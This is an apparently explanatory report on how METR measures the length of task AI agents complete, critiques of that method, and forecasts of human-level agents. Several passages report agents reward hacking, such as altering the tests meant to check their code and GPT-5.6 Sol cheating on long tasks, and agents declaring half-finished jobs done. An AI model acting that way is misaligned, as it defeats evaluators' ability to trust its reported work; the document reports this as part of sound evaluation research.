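# Long-horizon AI agents and whether benchmark trends show them approaching human-level performance

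## Agents, long tasks and the argument from trends

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. In a chat product, the model writes one answer and stops, and a person reads it and decides what to do with it before typing the next message. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. It receives a goal, such as repairing a program that crashes, and chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a command. It then receives the result and chooses the next action, until it stops or reaches a limit on time or money.

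AI companies want agents that can take over work that a skilled person needs hours, days or weeks to do. Much of the debate about how close AI is to human ability now centers on one measurement, the length of task that agents can complete, counted in the time a person would need. That length has grown fast. Some researchers conclude that human-level AI is a few years away or less. Others think that the measurement covers too narrow a range of work, or that the growth will slow before AI reaches human level.

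### The harness

The software around the model is called the harness, or scaffold. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of some 1,500 papers, lists its parts: the control loop, an isolated environment where the tools run, a memory that the agent can write to and read, routines for recovering from errors, and sometimes a way to pass parts of the job to other agents. The memory matters because a model can attend to only a limited amount of text at once, and the record of a long job can exceed that limit. A harness can summarise or discard old steps to stay within the limit, but it may lose a decision that the agent will need later.

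Chen and colleagues report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. An agent's score therefore measures the model and the harness together. The researchers consider how to divide the credit between the two an open problem.

### What makes a task long

A long-horizon task has many steps that depend on one another. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, illustrates this in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of running results. Someone who solves 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems has done a one-hour task 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task. Searching ten million words for a few facts isn't a long-horizon task either, because in both cases many people, or many copies of a model, could split the work without talking to each other. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new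 fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried.

Chen and colleagues measure a task's horizon by the number of steps in it. METR uses human time, which is how long the task takes a skilled person. Human time indicates how difficult the task is, not how long the agent runs, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. The failures that Chen and colleagues describe fit this: an agent loses track of an earlier decision, declares a half-finished job done, or drifts away from the goal. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo had already given some reasons why length itself makes tasks hard. He argued that the longer a model works,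 the further it strays from the situations it met in training. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power and calendar time, so developers can gather less data.

### Baselines and saturation

Calling an agent "human-level" on a set of tasks requires a human baseline, which is the score or completion time of people on the same tasks. The baseline depends heavily on who those people are. METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, but it gives them problems they have never seen, in code they do not know. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. An agent that matches a new hire may still be well behind an employee who has worked on that code for years.

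A second difficulty is that ordinary benchmarks saturate. Each is a fixed set of problems, and once models solve nearly all of them, strong systems all get about the same score, which has little room to rise however much the models improve. The forum post *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* argues that benchmark scores for the AIs of 2035 cannot be projected because nobody has yet built benchmarks hard enough to challenge them.

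METR got round this by placing tasks of very different lengths on a single scale, the time they take humans, and reporting each agent's time horizon, the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. The scale has no upper limit, but any given set of tasks can only measure horizons up to a certain length. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and its November update added much longer tasks.

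### Three meanings of "human-level"

People usually call what they are forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), but they define the term differently. METR cites a definition from as early as 1997, in a discussion of international security. Three later definitions matter here.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because the definition only requires "most" work, a system could meet it and still do many jobs badly. The charter also sets no limit on cost and gives no way to check whether a system meets the definition.

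*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of AI experts and practised forecasters, uses a far more demanding definition. The system must be commercially available and cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every primarily non-physical occupation, it must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks.

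Ngo proposed replacing the single threshold with "t-AGI", a system that does better on most kinds of mental work than most experts would in a given time t. The time limit applies only to the experts, not to the AI. A one-second AGI can recognise objects and answer trivia. A one-hour AGI can sit exams, write short articles and do most tasks in white-collar jobs, and a one-month AGI can found a startup or write a large piece of software. Ngo says a one-year AGI can do "basically everything", because he thinks people can nearly always break longer projects into parts.

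A one-hour AGI is an agent that beats most experts at nearly any desk task they could finish in an hour, but cannot stay coherent on anything longer than a day. It probably fails OpenAI's definition of AGI, because so much paid work consists of projects that somebody has to run for weeks without supervision. If the same agent could stay coherent for a month, it may well meet OpenAI's definition. It would still fail the Forecasting Research Institute's definition if the best tenth of trial lawyers, or of any other single desk profession, did better work, or if it cost ten times what they do.

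Two people who give different dates for "AGI" may not disagree, because they may mean different things by the term. In November 2026, when forecasts were shifting by the week, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz began his discussion in *Quickly, There's No Time* with the question "Time Until What?"

Ngo also used his scale to extrapolate. Asked in the comments on his 2023 post when AI would stay coherent over several days, he answered "6-7 years away", calling the estimate haphazard. He reasoned that systems were then at one second, that a day was about 10,000 seconds, and that t might grow tenfold every year and a half, so four tenfold increases would take six years. A commenter replied that growth would speed up, partly because AI would start doing AI research. Both were guessing at the rate. METR's chart later provided a measured trend, though for a narrower quantity.

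### The argument in four premises

According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who share the chart often imply, or say outright, that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Spelled out, the reasoning runs like this:

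1. Laboratories are training agents to do long tasks.
2. The length of task that agents complete has grown exponentially.
3. This growth shows no sign of levelling off below human performance.
4. The tests stand for the work that matters.

Therefore, human-level agents are near.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The training method, however, bears on premise 4. Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and training strengthens whatever led to success. As Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains, this works best where a computer can check the answer,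 as in coding and mathematics. A computer can also check METR's original tasks, so scores on them could rise faster than ability at work that a computer can't check.

The objections to premise 2 concern the use of human completion time to measure difficulty more than they concern the data. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. He found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rises by nearly the same amount with each doubling, so the result qualifies the exponential trend but does not overturn it.

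Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability*, arguing that claims of exponential AI progress and claims that AI has hit a wall both require a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same increase in temperature. Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI capability, so benchmark results can rank models but cannot measure how much better one is than another. This argument has less force for someone interested in the length of tasks agents can complete, because testing whether an agent can do a week's work does not require a general scale of ability.

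METR accepts premise 3 as far as its own data go, because it has seen no evidence that growth is slowing. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts that it will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. The post still gives a median estimate of three years until AGI, so it is possible to expect a slowdown and accept the argument's conclusion.

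The wording of premise 3 is also a problem, because METR's chart doesn't show a human level. A t-AGI has to beat people, whereas a time horizon measures only an agent's success rate on tasks that some person has completed, and it could keep doubling indefinitely. The comparison with people becomes strange when tasks are very long. Andrew Wiles spent about seven years proving Fermat's Last Theorem, but so many skilled mathematicians had tried and failed that it would be odd to call the proof something mathematicians can do in seven years. An agent that succeeded at half of all such tasks might be well past human level.

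Premise 4 is the most disputed, and METR is among those who do not accept it as it stands. It says that an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs, because METR's test tasks come mainly from software and neighbouring fields, need little background knowledge and have clear criteria of success, which most jobs lack. The November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added more open-ended work. Newsroom America reports that the models did worse on this work, and that they fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, for instance. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said that this did not surprise him.

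In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam grants that the charts may be right about the benchmark but denies that they describe real work. He cites company data which, by his estimate, show that agents inside OpenAI complete tasks of about 16 minutes 80% of the time. OpenAI's figure of 46% success on tasks of two to four hours is also for the company's research in that year. The two figures can both be right, because the tasks agents complete 80% of the time are shorter than those they complete about half the time.

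Those who accept the conclusion most firmly add a fifth premise to these four, that AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Someone who accepts this premise can expect growth faster than the past trend. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, and Ajeya Cotra of METR, all of whom think extremely powerful AI may be very close. Kokotajlo and Cotra both describe this feedback loop. Mother Jones also reports Cotra's view that the debate most urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

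### Two senses of levelling off

When people say that progress is levelling off, they may be talking about successive models or about a single attempt at a task.

Levelling off across models means that newer models improve less and less on older ones. It shows up as a flattening curve when the best score is plotted against release date. Flattening is much better evidence of levelling off when many problems remain unsolved than near the top of a saturated test, where it proves little because few problems are left to solve.

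Levelling off within a run means one agent gains less and less from extra time or money on the same task. To test for this, you keep the model fixed, raise its budget, and compare the result with what people achieve when they get more time. A commenter under Ngo's post gave an extreme example: if GPT-4 could not answer a hard question about string theory in five minutes, it probably could not answer it in 1,000 years. Ngo had set the matter aside, expecting that the obstacle would usually be whether a system could do a task at all, and that a system that could do it would almost always need only a tiny share of the world's computing power.

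Progress from one model to the next and progress within a single long run can each happen without the other. If every agent stopped making headway after a few hours, but each new model got further before it stopped, a chart of results across models would climb steadily even though every run levelled off. Or new models might stop improving while companies kept getting better results from old ones by paying for longer runs.

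METR's chart is mainly evidence about the first possibility. METR runs each agent six times per task, up to a limit on time and on the amount of text processed, and counts successes, so an agent that stalls halfway counts as a failure. Premise 3 is about successive models, so it could be true even if every agent stalled. The conclusion would still be doubtful, because a person three weeks into a month-long project is usually still learning things that make the fourth week go better.

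## How METR measures the length of task an agent can complete

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, by Thomas Kwa and colleagues. The researchers timed people on a set of tasks, ran agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to each agent's results. METR has since replaced and added tasks but still uses much the same procedure.

### Tasks and human times

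The tasks come from three collections. HCAST covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and RE-Bench contains machine learning research problems. SWAA is a set of very short software tasks, which METR needed because early models such as GPT-2 fail at nearly everything longer. Without SWAA, Kwa says, the error bars would be extremely wide.

The 2025 suite, Time Horizon 1.0 (TH1.0), has 170 tasks. TH1.1, which METR released in January 2026, has 228. METR added 73 HCAST tasks, dropped 15 tasks and revised 53. Most of the dropped or revised tasks had confusing instructions, scoring errors, or a loophole that let an agent pass without doing the work.

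Each task has written instructions, a place to submit a solution, and a program that checks whether the solution passes. Some of the easiest tasks only require looking up a fact. Other tasks require writing a working function or training a classifier (a program that sorts data into categories), and the longest take a person about 30 hours.

To time the tasks, METR hires professionals, gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. Each task typically gets about four attempts. According to emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, METR paid people extra for speed or success. An attempt failed if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer, or reached the eight-hour time limit.

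METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it, excluding failed attempts. If two people took one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is the square root of one times four, or two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Human times vary a lot, and a geometric mean keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. Kwa estimates that ordinary averages would make the measured lengths about 25% longer. For 29% of the TH1.1 tasks, METR had no usable human times, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure instead.

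METR discards failed attempts, which makes tasks look shorter than they are. If three people finish in about five hours and a fourth is still working at the eight-hour limit, METR records five hours. Kwa accepts that treating the fourth attempt as evidence of "more than eight hours" would raise the estimates. METR left such attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. However, METR thinks its times probably overstate what an expert who already knew the project would need, because the contractors are new to each project.

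### Running the agents

METR first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks and chooses a harness that suits the model. It then runs the agent six times on each task in the main set, within fixed limits on time and text. The scoring program marks each run as a success or failure.

METR then checks for reward hacking, where an agent passes a task by exploiting the scoring, for instance by changing the test meant to check its code. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people review the flagged runs and change the scores where necessary. They also check that the limit on how much text the agent could process was high enough, since reaching that limit does not show that the task was too hard for the agent. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

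METR learns much less from six runs of one task than it would from runs of six different tasks, because an agent mostly either can do a task or can't. Fithian and Drew Nguyen calculated that if the runs were independent, an agent's runs on a task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time. In METR's data, this happens 83% of the time. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours doesn't have a 50% chance of succeeding at every two-hour task.

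### From successes to a time horizon

For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the probability of success from the human time of the task:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The slope b determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half. Because the formula uses base-2 logarithms, each doubling of task length changes the bracket by the same amount, whether from one hour to two or from eight to sixteen.

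Suppose an agent has a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.46. A 1.5-hour task is three halvings below the horizon, so the bracket equals 3, and multiplying it by the slope gives 1.38. The predicted success rate is 1/(1 + exp(−1.38)), or about 80%. A 24-hour task is one doubling above the horizon, so the rate is 1/(1 + exp(0.46)), or 39%, and at 48 hours it is 28%. This agent would therefore complete some tasks much longer than its horizon, but fail about one in five 1.5-hour tasks.

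The same curve gives the 80% horizon, which in this example is that hour and a half.

Some tasks belong to families of close variants, and an agent that can do one variant can often do the others. METR gives tasks in large families less weight so that these families don't dominate the fit. For the confidence interval, it repeats the whole calculation many times on random resamples of the families, tasks and runs, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. The interval shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks are in the suite. It doesn't cover errors that all the tasks share, such as testers being too slow on every task.

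### Results from GPT-4 onward

METR then plots each horizon against the model's release date, on a scale where each doubling takes up the same height, and draws a straight line through the models that were the best when they were released. The slope gives the doubling time. METR calculates the horizons without using the release dates, so the method doesn't force the points onto a line.

The 2025 paper covered twelve models, whose horizons ranged from two seconds for GPT-2 to just under an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An exponential curve fitted these horizons much better than a linear trend or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. METR didn't adopt an S-shaped curve, which would imply an eventual ceiling, because it had seen no slowdown. The early part of such a curve looks like an exponential, and small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

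The table shows 50% horizons, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets where METR gave them. The last column contains values from after March 2026, when METR corrected an error in its curve fitting.

| Model | Date | TH1.0 | TH1.1, before correction | TH1.1, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 min (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) | |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 8.5 min (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 min (1.6–7.5) | |
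| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min (28–94) | 60 min (32–106) | |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 min (48–165) | 121 min (74–201) | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 18 min (1.1–4.7 h) | 3 h 34 min (2.0–8.0 h) | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min (1.8–21 h) | 5 h 20 min (2.8–12 h) | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | | 14 h 30 min | about 12 h (5–66 h) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | May 2026 (METR's result) | | | at least 16 h |
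| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 (METR's result) | | | 11 h, 71 h or over 270 h |

From 2019 to 2025, the doubling time was 196 days, or about seven months. The change of suite hardly affected this figure, partly because METR kept the old values for the oldest models instead of rerunning them. For models since 2023, the doubling time is 165 days on TH1.0 and 131 days on TH1.1. For models since 2024, it is 109 days on TH1.0 and 89 days on TH1.1.

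The switch from TH1.0 to TH1.1 shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, although most of the tasks are the same. The measured horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR attributes this to the new tasks, which it thinks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It also moved its tests to different software, which had less effect, although GPT-4o and o3 did slightly better on the old software. The finding that horizons have grown exponentially is therefore more certain than any particular doubling time.

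### Where the suite ran out

METR can only locate an agent's horizon if the suite contains both tasks the agent can do and tasks it can't. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the suite. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, double the estimate for GPT-5.2, which was released two months earlier. This seemed to show that progress was speeding up, but the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR's David Rein. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the previous few months was real.

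With so few failures in the data, small choices in the calculation also began to affect the results. The error in METR's curve fitting concerned regularization, a penalty that discourages a fit from following noise in the data. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. Recent models would be more exposed because an agent that passes most of the tasks in the suite has a 50% point near or beyond the longest tasks, and METR has to extend the curve to find it. A slightly flatter curve then crosses 50% at a much longer task length. For an agent in the middle of the range, results on both sides of the 50% point constrain the curve.

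A 20% error is small next to the confidence intervals and amounts to about a third of a doubling. Cheating caused much larger differences. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model had cheated. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. The estimate is higher when METR counts cheating runs as successes than when it counts them as failures. With only a few dozen very long tasks in the suite, rescoring a few of them can move the curve a long way.

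It isn't obvious whether cheating should count as success or failure. An agent that cheats has not done the task, so counting the attempt as a success overstates what it can do. But if the agent could have done the task honestly without the shortcut, counting a failure understates its ability. Someone deciding whether to give the agent work may prefer the lower figure, which counts cheating as failure, because they want to know how often the work will get done. That figure could falsely reassure someone worried about what the agent is capable of.

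METR did not call GPT-5.6 Sol's figures robust, and its TH1.1 chart ends a month earlier, with Claude Mythos Preview.

### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's results on a new task suite, TH2. With its much longer tasks included, the length of task an agent can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. Newsroom America reports that the exponential trend continues for some capabilities.

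A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is longer than the 89 days METR had calculated for models since 2024 but much shorter than the seven months in the original paper. Adding longer tasks did not bring the doubling time back towards seven months, which suggests that the fast growth of 2025 and early 2026 did not come only from agents reaching the end of a suite with too few hard tasks.

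Longer tasks do make it harder to measure how long people take, though. Four attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours of skilled work, and some people may not finish. A month before Kinniment and colleagues' update, Fithian and Nguyen wrote that extending the benchmark beyond 30 hours seemed difficult. The update's title says that the capabilities it covers "are getting harder to measure".

### Weak evidence on long tasks

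The difficulty was already visible in TH1.1, which has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of them, and the other 26 had estimated lengths. Adding more long tasks narrowed the statistical uncertainty, with the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval falling from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But the interval doesn't account for errors in the estimated lengths.

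METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that if METR systematically overestimates or underestimates the length of long tasks, it could misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025, since only recent models do well enough for those tasks to affect their results. Kwa replies that the longest tasks in the suite are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so even an error that grows with task length would barely change the doubling time.

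Both can be right, because they cover different periods. Suppose the long tasks were half as long as METR thought, so that Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 2 hours 40 minutes instead of 5 hours 20 minutes. From GPT-2 in February 2019 to Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the horizon would have doubled about 12 times instead of 13, and the average doubling time would rise from 6.1 months to 6.6. From the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, it would have doubled 5.5 times instead of 6.5, and the doubling time would rise from 3.7 months to 4.4. The error affects the recent rate more, but recent growth would still be well ahead of the long-run rate.

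The first suite also had few tasks near the time horizons of the best models of 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* mentions a limit of "14 samples" and refers readers to a critique by Shashwat Goel. The number appears to refer to tasks of one to four hours, which Goel's critique was about, since the whole suite had 170 tasks. With so few tasks in that range, a developer could raise its model's time horizon on METR's chart a lot by improving the model on a handful of particular problems, without improving it as much at long tasks in general.

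Kwa largely concedes the point about numbers. He says METR did the least work needed to establish a sufficiently robust result, because building tasks and paying people to attempt them were very expensive. He thinks the number of tasks was fine at first but became a problem once METR had too few tasks longer than two hours to test newer models.

Nathan Witkin, who wrote the critique that Transformer published, objects to the testers as well as the tasks, arguing that METR relied on an "exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers". Kwa agrees that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's testers. If they did every task in half the time, every horizon would halve, which would matter a great deal in judging whether an agent can do a day's work. The doubling time would stay the same unless the testers were slower by a different factor on long tasks than on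 short ones. METR has little evidence on that, because it has measured times for just 5 of the 31 longest tasks.

### Equal multiples are not equal steps

Fithian and Nguyen used item-response theory, a method psychologists developed for exams, to test METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty. They used the record of which AI systems succeeded at which METR tasks to estimate each system's ability and each task's difficulty together. They could then look at how a task's difficulty for AIs changes with the time it takes humans.

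Task difficulty hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes. If 15-minute tasks are barely harder than four-minute tasks, an agent that succeeds at half of the four-minute tasks will succeed at almost half of the 15-minute ones. A slightly better agent will reach 50% at 15 minutes, so its time horizon will be nearly four times as long even though its success rate is hardly higher at any task length. The new curves changed the horizons of models in this range the most, in some cases moving them outside METR's 95% intervals. They also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the straight-line version on all 12 accuracy measures that Fithian and Nguyen used.

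This makes some of the growth since GPT-4 less impressive. On TH1.1, the best horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, about 6.5 doublings. About three of those doublings were below 30 minutes, almost entirely in the flat region. A doubling time calculated from 2023 or 2024 onward therefore includes some easy doublings.

The flat region can't explain the speed of progress in 2025, because all of that growth was above it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of an hour in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours a year later, which is a doubling every 3.3 months. If the horizon for Opus 4.6 were 5 hours, the bottom of its interval, it would have doubled every five months or a little more, which is still faster than the long-run trend.

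Fithian and Nguyen also plotted each AI's estimated ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and better than the corrected horizons did. METR's numbers may therefore measure ability on this set of tasks well but task length less accurately. This supports the shape of METR's chart but weakens the literal reading that an agent with a 15-minute horizon can do 15-minute tasks half the time.

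The relationship between difficulty and human time could bend again on longer tasks. Doubling a task's length from 50 hours to 100 may not add the same difficulty as doubling it from one hour to two. Very long projects may mostly repeat the kinds of problem found in shorter ones, in which case an agent that can handle a week-long project could also handle a month-long one. Or they may require something that short tasks never test, in which case agents would stall. A straight-line fit would not reveal either pattern, so Fithian and Nguyen recommend publishing a plot of difficulty against human time alongside the horizons whenever a suite gains longer tasks.

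### Common misreadings

In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa listed ways people misread the time horizon. He thought many people overstated its precision and drew conclusions the evidence did not fully support. Claude Opus 4.5's official time horizon was then 4 hours 49 minutes, but Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He said it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

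A model's horizon also depends on the kind of work. When METR applied its method to other fields, horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. In some cases, length may not predict success at all. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why it doesn't reflect difficulty for AI.

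The choice of tasks could also bias the results. Benchmark builders mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but might in a year or two. If they tend to pick the kinds of work that AI is about to master, scores will rise faster than on a random sample of tasks of the same length. METR's tasks also resemble the computer-graded problems used in training, which is hard to avoid. Kwa says METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the laboratories do to keep this resemblance from inflating the scores.

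People also convert horizons into labour savings too directly. An agent with a four-hour horizon can't take over every task under four hours, because some work is only worth handing over if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation either. A better agent may need help half as often, but its failures will probably involve more complicated problems, which take a person longer to fix. To measure the time saved, researchers would have to record how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and finishing the work themselves.

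Horizons of months or years are harder still to interpret, because METR's tasks are self-contained and most projects of that length require collaboration. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could replace a person on a three-year project if a manager gave it the usual feedback, or that it could do the whole job alone. The TH1 tasks included no back-and-forth with a person, so the results could not show which interpretation is right.

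Kwa still stands by the main result. He cared more about the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the date when the trend would reach month-long tasks than about the exact horizon of any one model. He points out that the trend's slope would be about the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

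## The case that the trend leads to human-level agents

If the trend that Kwa defends continues, agents will reach month-long tasks in 2027 or 2028. Those who take this prospect most seriously include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, METR's Ajeya Cotra, and the leading AI companies. They rely on different evidence. Cotra argues from METR's chart and from what agents have recently built. The AI Futures Project also used to start from the chart, but by late 2026 it relied more on signs that AI was speeding up work inside AI companies. The companies have data outsiders can't see, and they are also trying to build such agents.

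### What the companies are building

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. In September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had succeeded. It defines the intern as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Its next goal is to have, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that would advance deep learning and alignment research under human supervision.

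The definition of the intern is looser than it sounds. A person still has to choose the problem and specify it clearly enough for an agent to work on. The definition also sets no success rate, so a system that finished one three-day task in four could arguably meet it.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, whereas in June agents had still put in less work than people. By mid-August the median researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 worth of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the figure at the 90th percentile was $7,000. A growing number of researchers ran four or more agents at once. Agents wrote code and ran experiments, but they rarely did high-level planning. These figures measure how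 much OpenAI uses its agents rather than what the agents produce, and three agent-workdays may produce much less than three days of a researcher's work, or occasionally much more.

Anthropic has given an earlier date, predicting "powerful AI" by early 2027. The term comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work on its own for hours, days or weeks. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the AI safety research group Redwood Research gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction. But it wishes the company had been more precise and had also predicted intermediate milestones, so that outsiders could check whether progress was on course. Redwood concludes that the prediction is unlikely to come true.

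### Training and running an agent for long tasks

Companies extend the tasks agents can do partly by training the model and partly by improving the harness. In reinforcement learning, a developer might give the model a program with a bug and tests that fail because of it. A script runs the tests after each attempted repair and records a score. This lets the developer run far more attempts than people could grade.

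Long tasks make this harder, because the score may come only after hundreds of actions. An attempt with one bad decision and 299 good ones can get the same failing mark as an attempt that went wrong from the start. Developers can also score intermediate steps, but only if they can find ones that a computer can check.

Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OneDayAgent*, describe a harness for everyday jobs, such as researching a topic on the web and turning the findings into a report. It works as follows:

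1. A planner splits the request into at most six subtasks.
2. The agent works through them in order. After each one it passes on a short answer and any files it has made, so the next subtask doesn't start with the full record of the last.
3. When the accumulated text reaches 90% of what the model can take in, the harness replaces the older steps with a summary. It keeps the original request and the most recent steps.
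4. A checker compares the finished product with the original request, and the agent repairs whatever is missing or inconsistent without starting again.

To see which parts helped, Zheng and colleagues ran one model, GLM-5.2, on the same 104 tasks with parts of the harness switched off. Without planning or checking, it scored 0.771 out of 1. Adding either one raised the score to 0.804, and adding both raised it to 0.821 but lengthened the average run from 28 minutes to 54. The researchers never switched off the memory functions, because without them the agent ran out of room or lost its place and couldn't finish. The choice of model made a bigger difference than planning and checking, with five models in the full harness scoring between 0.613 and 0.821.

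Those runs lasted about an hour, so they don't show that the same techniques would work on jobs that take weeks. For bigger jobs, companies also run many agents in parallel. A person or another agent assigns each one a part of the project and combines the results.

### The port of Bun

Agents rewrote Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, in another programming language. They produced 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than one engineer could write or even read carefully.

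A port suits agents unusually well, though. The old program specifies nearly everything the new one should do, so the engineer doesn't have to work out what users want, which is often the slow part of building software. A script can run both programs and compare the results, and different agents can translate different files. The number of lines is also a poor guide to how long the job would have taken people, since translating a line takes less thought than deciding what it should do.

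Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify is about 20 times the one on METR's suite, with a factor well above 100 plausible. Its author had expected a factor of about four. Horizons on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's suite.

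METR measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. If Redwood's factors apply to that model, its horizon would be about 240 hours, or six working weeks, on easily verified software tasks, and four to six hours on a typical task inside an AI company. The same agent could rebuild a very large program and still fail at half the jobs that take an employee most of a day. The Bun port is good evidence that agents can sustain a very large job when they get feedback at each step on whether their work is correct, but it is much weaker evidence about jobs without that feedback.

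### Extending the line

If METR's trend continues, the time until agents reach a target horizon is the number of doublings still needed, log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon), multiplied by the doubling time.

In May 2026, METR estimated that the early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. A work-month of about 167 hours is 3.4 doublings away, which would take about 12 months at the rate on METR's newest suite (one doubling every 3.6 months) or 24 months at the original rate (one every seven months). A work-year of 2,000 hours is 7.0 doublings away, which would take about 25 months at the faster rate or 49 at the slower one. At these rates, agents would reach a time horizon of one work-month between May 2027 and May 2028, and one work-year between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

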